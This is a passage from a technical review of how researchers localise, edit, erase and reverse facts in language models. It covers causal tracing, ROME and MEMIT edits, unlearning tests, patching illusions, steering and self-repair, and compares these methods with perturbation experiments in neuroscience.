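Tracing can place the same fact in different layers when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for this kind of experiment, traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts. The effect peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The weights were the same for all three prompts, so where they store the fact cannot have changed with the wording.

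The two prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". In a GPT-style model no position can read from later ones, so the clean activity up to "Tower" is identical. The four-layer difference must therefore come from the later words or from the random noise, not from what the model retrieved at the tower's name. These are only a few examples, but Hase and colleagues saw a related problem in GPT-J. When they restored fewer layers at a time, the peaks for many facts moved towards the first and last layers.

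Guo, Syed and colleagues developed the reply most fully in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They argue that tracing favours the parts of a model that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because these parts affect the output strongly and directly. Tracing tends to miss the parts that look the fact up, because their effect is more diffuse. Editing the extraction parts would change the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact available for answering other kinds.

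To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sports of 1,567 athletes from the model's activity after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned the model to give 16 or 64 of the athletes a new sport, training the same number of weights either in these layers or in the components that tracing picked out. They did this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

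The two kinds of edit differed most when the test changed the original wording. In multiple-choice questions, only the models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport with any consistency, and they led the others by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by tracing, but about 20% after edits in the lookup layers.

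This is good evidence that the location of an edit matters, provided the tests measure more than the answer to the original prompt. It also supports the criticism of tracing, since edits guided by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The advantage did not appear in every test, however. Most methods performed about equally well when the task was to make the model associate every player of one sport with golf, and relearning the CounterFact facts was too difficult after every method to show a difference between them.

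It is less certain that the lookup layers store the facts. An edit will hold up under many kinds of question if it comes before every part of the model that uses the fact, even if the fact comes from an earlier layer. In the two-layer model, an edit to layer 2 would be as robust as one to layer 1 if the model answered every question from the stream after layer 2. Guo and colleagues had no independent record of where the sports were stored, so they could not rule out an earlier layer.

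### Facts trained into known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, created such a record by choosing in advance which weights would learn which facts. They point out that checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. Mah and colleagues had solved the same problem for strokes by simulating the deficits.

The researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights eligible for assignment. Text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. The models learned many of the details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and performed about as well as before on general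 tests.

Boglioni and colleagues then used several methods to make the models forget the people in three of the groups, and checked which weights had changed. They scored each method by the probability that a random weight from the right set showed more sign of being targeted than a random weight from outside it. Random guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they also ran a simple method for which they specified the weights to change.

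For email addresses in the smaller model, a fine-tuning method called SimNPO suppressed the answers almost as well as a method that was given the right weights. Yet the weights SimNPO changed matched the location of the facts barely better than guessing would, with a location score of 0.515 against 0.915 for the other method. The erasure problem from the two-layer model therefore also occurs in a real language model where the storage location is known. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had already concluded from controlled experiments that changing the parameters identified by localisation does not reliably remove unwanted knowledge.

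The location did matter later, when Boglioni and colleagues gave the models some further training on other people's details and asked up to 200 times for each address the models should have forgotten. Models edited with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses, and those edited with SimNPO leaked more. Those edited with AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME that changes early and middle layers, leaked a large share, but AlphaEdit had also been the least effective at suppressing the answers initially. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the informed method did, so the attack does not always reverse a badly placed change.

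The experiment is a hard test for any method that edits whole layers, because the weights storing a fact were scattered at random through the model. Ordinary training may concentrate a fact more or spread it more widely. Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing on their models, but took AlphaEdit's choice of layers from earlier work. Their results show that a method can suppress a fact without finding the weights that hold it, but not whether tracing could have found those weights.

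## What a successful edit changes inside the model

Boglioni and colleagues knew where their facts were stored because they had put them there. Researchers who study ordinary models don't know this, so they often rely on a weaker check, which is to edit the suspected location and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If editing randomly chosen locations works equally well, success is little evidence of where the fact is stored. The check also doesn't show what happened to the old fact.

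### Editing attention heads chosen at random

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch applied this check to Alpaca-7B. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, 1,024 in total, and each head moves information between positions independently of the others. The behaviour they tested was truthfulness, measured on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

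Wang and Veitch followed an earlier method to find heads associated with truthfulness. They gave the model questions with true and false answers, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average output for false answers from the average for true ones, and added a multiple of this difference to the head's output while the model wrote its own answers. Other language models scored these answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The final score was the product of the two, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

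This simple steering worked much better at the 16 probed heads than at 16 sets of 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), where it often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. These results alone would have given an experimenter good reason to think that the probed heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each place. If o is the combined output of the heads in one layer, and W is the matrix that turns it into an addition to the residual stream, the edit adds

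(a · o) W b

to the stream. Training finds the vectors a and b. The number a · o sets the strength of the edit, and b sets what it adds and through which heads. Like ROME, this makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set b to zero for all the others. They trained on 6,560 pairs of true and false answers, so that the model came to favour the true ones.

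Editing the 16 probed heads this way worked about as well as applying the same training to every head in the model. But editing the random heads that had seemed useless before often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as training the whole model, and probes were not accurate on any of those five heads. If the 24 heads were typical, editing any one of about 200 heads in the model would work equally well.

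The conclusion changed because the simple method had given the probed heads a better edit as well as a possibly better location. It computed each steering vector from the same activity that the probe had used. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, the difference between its average outputs for the two is mostly noise, and adding noise does not make a model truthful. Training can instead find any addition that the later layers turn into truthful answers, so the head only has to provide a way into the residual stream, much as layer 2 did in the two-layer example.

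Location still made some difference, since edits to 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Setting b to zero restricts only where an edit writes, but the edit's strength, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer, so a "single-head" edit may use information from the other 31.

A more important limit is that truthfulness is a general tendency, whereas an edit about the Eiffel Tower should affect only that subject. Many heads might be able to shift the model towards cautious, accurate answers without being able to change one particular fact. Wang and Veitch's result therefore does not show that facts can be edited at random heads, although ROME's success in almost every layer of GPT-J suggests that facts, too, can be edited in many places. The result still shows that a successful edit must be compared with equally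 well-optimised edits elsewhere before it can support a claim about location.

### An intervention that creates its own pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way that an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied a narrower form, which copies only the value of a component's output along one direction rather than the whole output.

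Their simplest example is a network that receives a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

Only unit 3 contributes to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1), and we want to copy activity from a run with input 5, where they hold (5, 0, 5). We copy only the sum of units 1 and 2. The patch raises this sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each of the two units. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although unit 3 still holds 1. This happens because the patch uses a difference in unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, to activate unit 2, which was 0 in both original runs.

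MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of each MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should supply "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model completes these sentences and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method to find one direction in that MLP, and one in the residual stream, that seemed to carry the order of the names.

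The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log odds for the correct name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the unpatched log odds. At 100% the model gives the two names equal odds on average, and above 100% it gives the wrong name higher odds.

| Activity replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
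| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the MLP's activations along one direction had a much larger effect than replacing all of them, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the replacement had activated a normally dormant pathway. They called the apparent discovery of a meaningful direction an "interpretability illusion".

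Some of the researchers who developed the optimisation method objected. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because it can reject a correct answer. For example, when they apply this test to unit 3 in the three-unit network, patching what remains of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

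That figure depends on using the remaining direction at its reduced length. If we restore it to length one, as patching a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction passes the test too, because this network has only one output and so only one direction that affects it. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also treat a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the model's preference for the correct name can halve without changing any answer, for example when that name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. In this task, however, the model favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds would lower that to about 6 to 1. That is a large effect, even if other components keep the answer the same.

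The dispute matters for weight editing because Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to making a rank-one edit. An edit could therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing did not place them. Wu and colleagues object that in the experiment on facts, each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others. That is a good reason not to treat the directions as the model's own representation of facts, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison with weight editing, because ROME also fits each edit to one fact. The experiments show that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, but not that ROME's edits usually do.

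### Models edited with "is" and "is not"

An edit that replaces a fact should remove the old association from the weights that held it, while an edit that overrides the fact should leave those weights able to produce the old answer once the edit no longer takes effect. Most tests of editing instead check whether the model uses the new fact the way it uses other facts.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a simple test of this kind. One of their edits changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After this edit, the model should not continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also edited models with the negative statement, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then asked them what her mother language is.

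The study tested nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table shows how often Llama gave the new answer, Y, after editing with MEMIT. In the second and fourth percentage columns, the correct score is close to zero.

| Dataset | Edited with "is Y", asked "is" | Edited with "is Y", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not Y", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not Y", asked "is" |
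|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |

These failures occur partly because the edited MLP adds the same vector at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" follows, so only the later layers can take the negation into account. Editing with "is not English" does not help, because the method still searches for a vector that makes "English" the next word.

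Liu and colleagues conclude that editing exploits shortcuts instead of meaning, and that every method collapses on all four datasets. The second conclusion is too strong, because on Wiki-CounterFact, Llama seldom gave the new answer after "is not" if the edit had used the positive statement. None of the four conditions measures how often an unedited model continues "is not" with "French", so part of the failure may come from the models' general difficulty with negation.

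Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits from Multi-CounterFact, Llama produced the new answer 98.2% of the time but accepted the statement as true in 64.6% of the cases counted. For Qwen, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%.

The negation results favour neither overriding nor replacing. An edit could erase "French" completely and still attach "English" to the name so crudely that adding "not" has no effect on the model's answer. The true-or-false results are slight evidence for overriding, since a model that still holds the old fact would be more likely to label the new statement false. But the edit may affect the words "true" and "false" less than it affects the word "English".

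### Where the new answer comes from

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) looked inside GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B after editing. They compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For each method they kept about 50 successful and 50 failed edits of facts that the unedited model had known.

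They measured how much each attention or MLP part raised the probability of a word at the end of the prompt:

contribution = log p(word | stream with the part's output) − log p(word | stream without it)

A part that doubles an answer's probability contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Cao and colleagues calculated each part's contribution to the old and new answers, before and after each edit. After successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the increase in support for the new answer. Attention and MLPs together reduced support for the old answer, mainly in the middle layers. MLPs added little support for the new answer in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2.

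The reduced support for the old answer could mean that the edit overrode the old fact or replaced it, because a part's contribution also falls when it no longer receives the old fact. Cao and colleagues call the reduction "suppression", which suggests overriding. The measure is also ambiguous because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so a part that promotes "Rome" will tend to lower the probability of "Paris" even if it does nothing to "Paris" directly.

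Any change that ROME makes at the subject's name has to pass through attention, so the role of attention is not decisive either. In-context editing produced a broadly similar pattern, although it cannot have replaced anything in the weights, so the pattern favours neither account of the weight edits. The pattern is also observational, because Cao and colleagues did not block these contributions to see whether the edits then failed.

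### Doubts and consequences

If an edited model returns to its old answer when someone questions the new one, it may still store the old fact. Liu and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues found that carefully written prompts can make edited models revert. Xie and colleagues attributed this partly to the residual stream at the subject's last token in earlier layers, and partly to particular attention heads in later layers. This is evidence that the edit overrides the old fact rather than erasing it, provided that the prompts do not themselves supply the old answer.

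Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits with two kinds of prompt that cast doubt on the new answer. One repeats the new answer, calls it clearly wrong and asks the model to think again. The other also states the old fact and agrees with it. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL kept the new answer. MEGA, their own method, leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activity in layers 15 to 40 whenever a prompt seems to concern the edited fact.

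| | Edited prompt | After doubt | After the old fact is stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 36% | 7% |
| MEMIT | 81% | 25% | 3% |
| In-context editing | 99% | 6% | 1% |
| MEGA | 99% | 100% | 100% |

These scores do not indicate whether an edit overrides the old fact or replaces it. ROME's new answers were fragile, but that could happen even if the old fact had not survived, because a model that follows the prompt should change its answer when told that the answer is wrong, and the stronger prompt contains the old fact for it to copy. MEGA's new answers stayed the same under every prompt that expressed doubt, yet the original fact must still have been in the weights, because MEGA never changed them.

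A second weakness of edited models is that they often get the consequences of an edit wrong. After an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the edited fact correctly 96% of the time but got only 22% of such consequences right. For LLaMA2, the figures were 99% and 20%. When the question described Prince as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" instead of naming him, GPT-2 XL answered no questions of this kind correctly, and LLaMA2 only 4%.

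The Paisley Park question doesn't contain "Prince", the name that activates the edit. The edit can take effect only if the model identifies the founder as Prince and then retrieves his sibling through the edited weights. The question about the sibling's profession does contain the name, but the model also has to retrieve the new sibling's profession and combine the two facts.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that the consequences of an edited fact fail to follow because edits suppress old knowledge instead of changing it. Suppression could cause this, but so could replacing the old fact. If a model stores "Prince's sibling" in one place and looks it up only when "Prince" appears in the prompt, changing it there won't affect the answer to a question that doesn't name him. MEGA reached 45% on questions like the Paisley Park one in GPT-2 XL without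 changing any weights, although its preparation included prompts about logical implications. Failed consequences therefore show that an edit is shallow, but they don't show that the old fact survived it.

### Bringing the old answer back

The more direct test is to undo the edit using only the edited weights, as Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. ROME adds one rank-one matrix, so if that addition is unusually large, it should dominate the first few terms of the sum. Youssef and colleagues removed those terms.

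In GPT-2 XL, the largest term had almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing that one term restored the model's original next word for 87% of 310 edited facts, and removing 11 terms restored it for 94.5%. One edit had made the model place the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, and after the removal it again answered "Athens, Greece". The best results were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 the edit was spread over several terms, and removing only the largest restored 5% of the answers.

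These results support overriding in one sense, because the edited model must still contain enough information to produce the old answer, but they do not show which weights contain it. The old fact may lie in other layers, as in an edit to layer 2 of the two-layer model, or in the edited matrix itself. ROME's change responds to one direction in the subject's key, and the key usually has parts outside that direction. The original weights can still respond to those parts once the change is gone.

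Some old answers did not come back. At the best setting for GPT-J, the model still gave the new answer for about 2% of the facts and gave neither answer for 18%. In these cases, the edit might have destroyed the old fact, or the removal might have damaged the weights that carried it.

Youssef and colleagues also trained one of the model's layers to identify the new answer from an edited matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, it was up to 99% accurate on others. This shows that ROME edits are conspicuous, but it is not evidence that they override the old fact or that they replace it. *Position* (2025) reports, however, that edits made by methods such as MALMEN, which train a second network to calculate the changes, are still difficult to detect, especially when the facts tested differ from those used to train the detector.

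Holmov and colleagues asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. Using 3,000 edits, they trained a single mask that sets certain entries of the edited matrix to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the entries and made the old answer more probable than the new one in 82% of the unseen cases. In 77%, the model's top answer was the same as before the edit. These figures were 79% and 72% in LLaMA-3.2, and 68% and 66% in Qwen2.5. Masks for MEMIT edits worked about as well.

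The mask probably did not supply the old answers itself, even though its training rewarded them. The unseen edits concerned 1,697 different subjects, and one fixed pattern of zeros could hardly contain the right answer for each. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL, and 59% in LLaMA-3.2, for ten types of fact not used in training, so its success cannot be due only to learning which answers are common for the ten training types, such as languages or countries. The old answers must mostly have come from information still in the model. This is the best evidence here for overriding, though it also does not show which weights held the fact.

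Holmov and colleagues go further and propose that edits work by "hijacking" attention. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited MLP's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger. The contribution from attention rose sharply in later layers, while the contribution from later MLPs changed little. The mask removed the rise in attention's contribution, and keeping the mask in place during editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%.

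The fall shows that these entries matter, but the edits still succeed 38% of the time, so they do not strictly need them. The case for excessive attention is less secure. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers added to the answer. That amount can increase because the heads attend more to the subject or because the edit has put a stronger signal there for them to carry. Limiting the heads' attention directly, without touching the edited MLP, would help separate the two explanations. Griffin and colleagues' monkeys also regained voluntary control after stimulation had taken over their muscles, but the stimulation replaced natural activity only while the current was on, whereas an edit lasts until somebody removes it.

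A reversal that restores the old answer might hide the edit with a second change instead of removing it. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), which tries to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest, therefore treats restoring the old answer and removing the edit as separate questions.

Failure to restore the old answer is equally hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that changing the prompt only partly reversed in-context edits, with results that varied with the wording. Those edits changed no weights, so the old facts were still there. The edits that Youssef and colleagues could not reverse may also have left the old fact in place. Similarly, the mice that showed little fear after the drug still froze when light activated their tagged cells.

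## Where the comparison between brains and language models holds and where it fails

Griffin and colleagues used "hijacking" to describe a current taking over a monkey's muscles, and Holmov and colleagues used it to describe what an edit does to attention. The shared word is helpful only if the two interventions work alike. The table pairs each intervention on a brain with its nearest counterpart in a language model.

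| In a brain | In a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Adding a vector to the model's activity | Current fires whatever axons lie near the electrode, while the researcher chooses every number in the vector |
| Stimulation | Injecting a fact with a weight edit | Current stops when the experimenter switches it off, while an edit lasts but acts only when its key appears |
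| Inactivation | Ablation | Muscimol takes minutes to work and spreads by an uncertain amount, while ablation is immediate and exact |
| Lesion | Erasing weights | The rest of the brain changes after the loss, while the model's other weights stay as they were |

Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activity, is the closest match to brain stimulation, since both act only while the experimenter keeps them on. But the experimenter can choose the pattern that a steering vector adds to the residual stream, which isn't possible with electrical current. Current makes some neurons fire, silences others and can block signals that were already on their way.

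A weight edit resembles electrical stimulation less closely. The edit acts only when a prompt produces a key similar to the one it targeted, and then it acts every time, whereas an electrode fires the same axons whether the monkey is reaching for a peanut or sitting still. A weight edit is more like the changes Nabavi and colleagues made in rats when they used light to weaken and strengthen synapses. Those changes also lasted and took effect only when a particular input arrived.

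A researcher who ablates a component of a language model must choose what to put in place of its output, a choice that does not arise when muscimol is used to silence neurons. Replacing the output with zeros, with the component's average output or with its output on an unrelated prompt may each give different results.

In a model, a lesion and an inactivation are equivalent, because permanently setting a component's output weights to zero has the same effect as zeroing its output in every run. In rats, the two methods led to opposite conclusions about the motor cortex, because the brain had time to adjust after a lesion but not after sudden silencing. The methods can differ in this way in a model only if somebody trains it after the damage.

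### Pushing a system outside its normal range

If one neuron is usually quiet when another is active, and an experimenter makes both fire at once, it is hard to know what to conclude when the animal does something strange. Mehrdad Jazayeri, a neuroscientist at MIT, gives this example in the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) describe the problem geometrically in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*.

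Jazayeri and Afraz give each neuron its own axis, so that a single point represents the activity of all the neurons at one moment. With three neurons, the space has three dimensions. Most points in the space never occur, because the neurons share inputs and influence one another. The points that do occur during a task form a smaller region, which is the neurons' normal range of activity for that task. Jazayeri and Afraz draw this region as a curved surface and call it the intrinsic manifold.

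Suppose neuron 1 normally fires at the combined rate of neurons 2 and 3, and the three are firing at 30, 10 and 20 spikes a second. If a current raises neuron 2 to 20 and changes nothing else, the rates become 30, 20 and 20. This combination is outside the normal range, because neuron 1 should be firing at 40. An experimenter who recorded only neurons 2 and 3 would see 20 and 20, which is normal for that pair. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that every perturbation of a group of neurons has this problem to some extent, since it breaks the group's usual relationship with the rest of the brain.

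Connections between neurons can also push activity outside its normal range. Jazayeri and Afraz compare two circuits of three neurons. In the first, the neurons do not affect each other, so driving neuron 2 changes only neuron 2 and the activity stays in its normal range. In the second, neuron 2 excites neuron 1, but over part of the normal range another input cancels this excitation. When an electrode drives neuron 2, the cancelling input does not rise with it, so neuron 1 fires too. If neuron 1 controls the behaviour, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neuron 2 does.

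When there are many neurons, crude perturbations are likely to push their activity outside its normal range. If the normal activity of N neurons varies along only d dimensions, a push in a random direction has on average d/N of its squared length along those dimensions. With 1,000 neurons and ten dimensions, that is 1%, or about a tenth of the push's length. Stimulation in area MT probably avoids much of this problem, because neighbouring neurons there normally become active together.

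An experimenter's conclusions depend on whether the perturbation keeps neural activity within its normal range. If it does and the behaviour doesn't change, the neurons' activity may only accompany the behaviour, or the experimenter may need to control more neurons. If activity leaves the normal range, a lack of effect is much less informative, because the area may be irrelevant or the current may have failed to reproduce the activity through which the area normally works. Jazayeri and Afraz apply this to double dissociations. Suppose activating one cell type changes behaviour A but not B, and activating another changes B but not A. Either cell type might still contribute to the behaviour it didn't change, in a way that the stimulation didn't reproduce.

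Activity outside the normal range can also produce behaviour outside the normal range. When Hofer and colleagues stimulated the human retina with light spots nearly as narrow as a single cone cell, people saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz suspect that researchers who had started with such experiments might have missed the basic principle that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

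### How far interventions on language models stray

Interventions on language models can also easily push activity outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for patches that copy only some of a layer's numbers. Suppose normal activity fills a disc of radius r, and two runs give the points (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Copying the first number from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre and therefore outside the disc, although both numbers came from normal runs. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

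Grant and colleagues also compared natural activity with activity altered by three common methods, including a version of the optimisation method that Makelov, Lange and Nanda had criticised. All three methods changed the activity by more than natural samples differed from each other.

Such a shift does not always matter. If h is the layer's activity, v is the unwanted change and W is the next weight matrix, then W(h + v) = Wh whenever Wv = 0, and the rest of the model receives the same input. Other shifts activate pathways that are normally dormant, as in the three-unit network that returned the right number for the wrong reason, and they may also change behaviour that the experimenter did not test. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A patch that activates a dormant pathway still shows that the layer can affect the answer, but not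 that the model normally uses that pathway.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large a steering vector must be to work. They gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. In a second prompt, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They built the steering vector from the average output of selected attention heads on correct prompts and added it at the last token of the shuffled prompt. They did the same with Qwen and the past tense of verbs.

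The researchers measured the natural change, meaning the difference between the model's activity on the correct and shuffled prompts. The steering vector that worked was 26 times as long as the median natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Compared with copying in the correct prompt's activity at the steered layer and every later one, the vector produced 82% of the effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen. When the researchers reduced the vector to the size of the natural change, it did almost nothing. Copying in the correct prompt's activity at the steered layer alone produced less than 2% of the effect.

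In a normal run, the last token probably collects information about the task over many layers, so a natural change at a single layer isn't enough. Steering replaces this gradual process with one very large change. The ratios of 26 and 77 may not be typical, since Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, both chosen because steering worked well. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, so direction mattered as well as size, but Qwen also responded to several other vectors of the same length.

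Weight edits may work in a similar way, since Holmov and colleagues found that ROME greatly increased the edited MLP's contribution to the answer. But the size of that contribution doesn't measure how far it is from the normal range.

Steering can also fail because of the path it takes through the model's activity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes attempts to shift the distribution of numbers that a model predicted. The model's normal activity followed a curve as the distribution moved. Adding a vector, which moves the activity in a straight line, tended to produce predictions unlike the intended distribution. Steering along the curve kept predictions much closer to the intended distribution.

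Other interventions keep activity close to normal and still have specific effects. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment on Google's Gemma 3. Activity at two neighbouring token positions was almost equally close to normal before the patch, with a similarity of 0.999 to the clean run. Patching the first position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the second recovered none. A general disturbance of the model would not explain why only the first patch had an effect.

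Shih and colleagues also found a case where a model used what they had written into it correctly. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves and had only two possible values. The researchers switched this value inside the model but left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the switched value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

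This is a much stricter test than asking whether an edit produces the desired answer. A steering vector on the first version of the task produced the desired next state 64% of the time, which looks almost as good. Yet at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions the researchers had identified as carrying the state. They acknowledge that later layers might have turned the vector into the right state. The questions about Prince's sibling suggest that most factual edits have not passed a comparable test.

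### Compensation within a single run

When a researcher ablates a layer of a language model, later layers may partly make up for the loss before the model produces its next word. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a Chinchilla-family model with 7 billion weights, using the CounterFact prompts, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played.

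They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer (the model converts these scores into probabilities). The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing the output removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

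To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effects again after each ablation. In their main example, they ablated attention in layer 18, and attention in layer 20 then added much more to the answer. The other attention layers barely changed. Some later MLPs normally lower the score of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

Suppose layer 18 adds 3 points to the score, layer 20 adds 1, and the later MLPs subtract 1, giving a total of 3. When an experimenter ablates layer 18, layer 20 adds 2 and the MLPs subtract 0.5, so the total is 1.5. The score has fallen by only 1.5 points, so an experimenter who relied on ablation would underestimate layer 18's contribution by half.

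This self-repair is usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues point out that the score still fell on average in the Chinchilla model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair seldom restored exactly what the head had contributed. Its amount varied widely between prompts, and later parts of the model sometimes overcorrected.

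The model does not learn anything, because its weights stay the same, so it does no better on its thousandth run with the ablation than on its first. The later layers apply the same calculations to a different input. A layer would behave this way if it added the answer only when the stream lacked it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might encourage backups, but this model was trained without it.

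Recovery in an animal can involve physical changes. The finches' song circuit needed hours to regain its activity after a lesion, so the results depended on when the researchers tested the birds. The timing of a test makes no difference in a model. A researcher can also prevent self-repair in a model by fixing the later layers' outputs at their values from the normal run, which nobody can do with an entire brain.

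Animals can also compensate quickly. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on the premotor cortex of mice, where neural activity before a movement signals which movement is coming. Silencing a large area on one side of the brain did not affect this signal, but silencing both sides strongly disrupted it, even when the total volume silenced was the same. Each side had apparently compensated for the other during the silencing. This is closer to self-repair in a model than the finches' recovery is.

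Self-repair makes it harder to infer a storage location from an ablation, but it is not evidence that the model stores a second copy of the fact. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers at the final token, where attention collects information from earlier in the sentence. This left intact whatever the model had retrieved at "Wagner", so layer 20 could have read it from the same place as layer 18.

ROME searches for its vector with all the later layers running, so the search already accounts for anything those layers do to counteract the edit. Ablation involves no such search, so ablating a layer may have little effect on an answer that an edit to the same layer can easily change.

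### What a model allows that an animal does not

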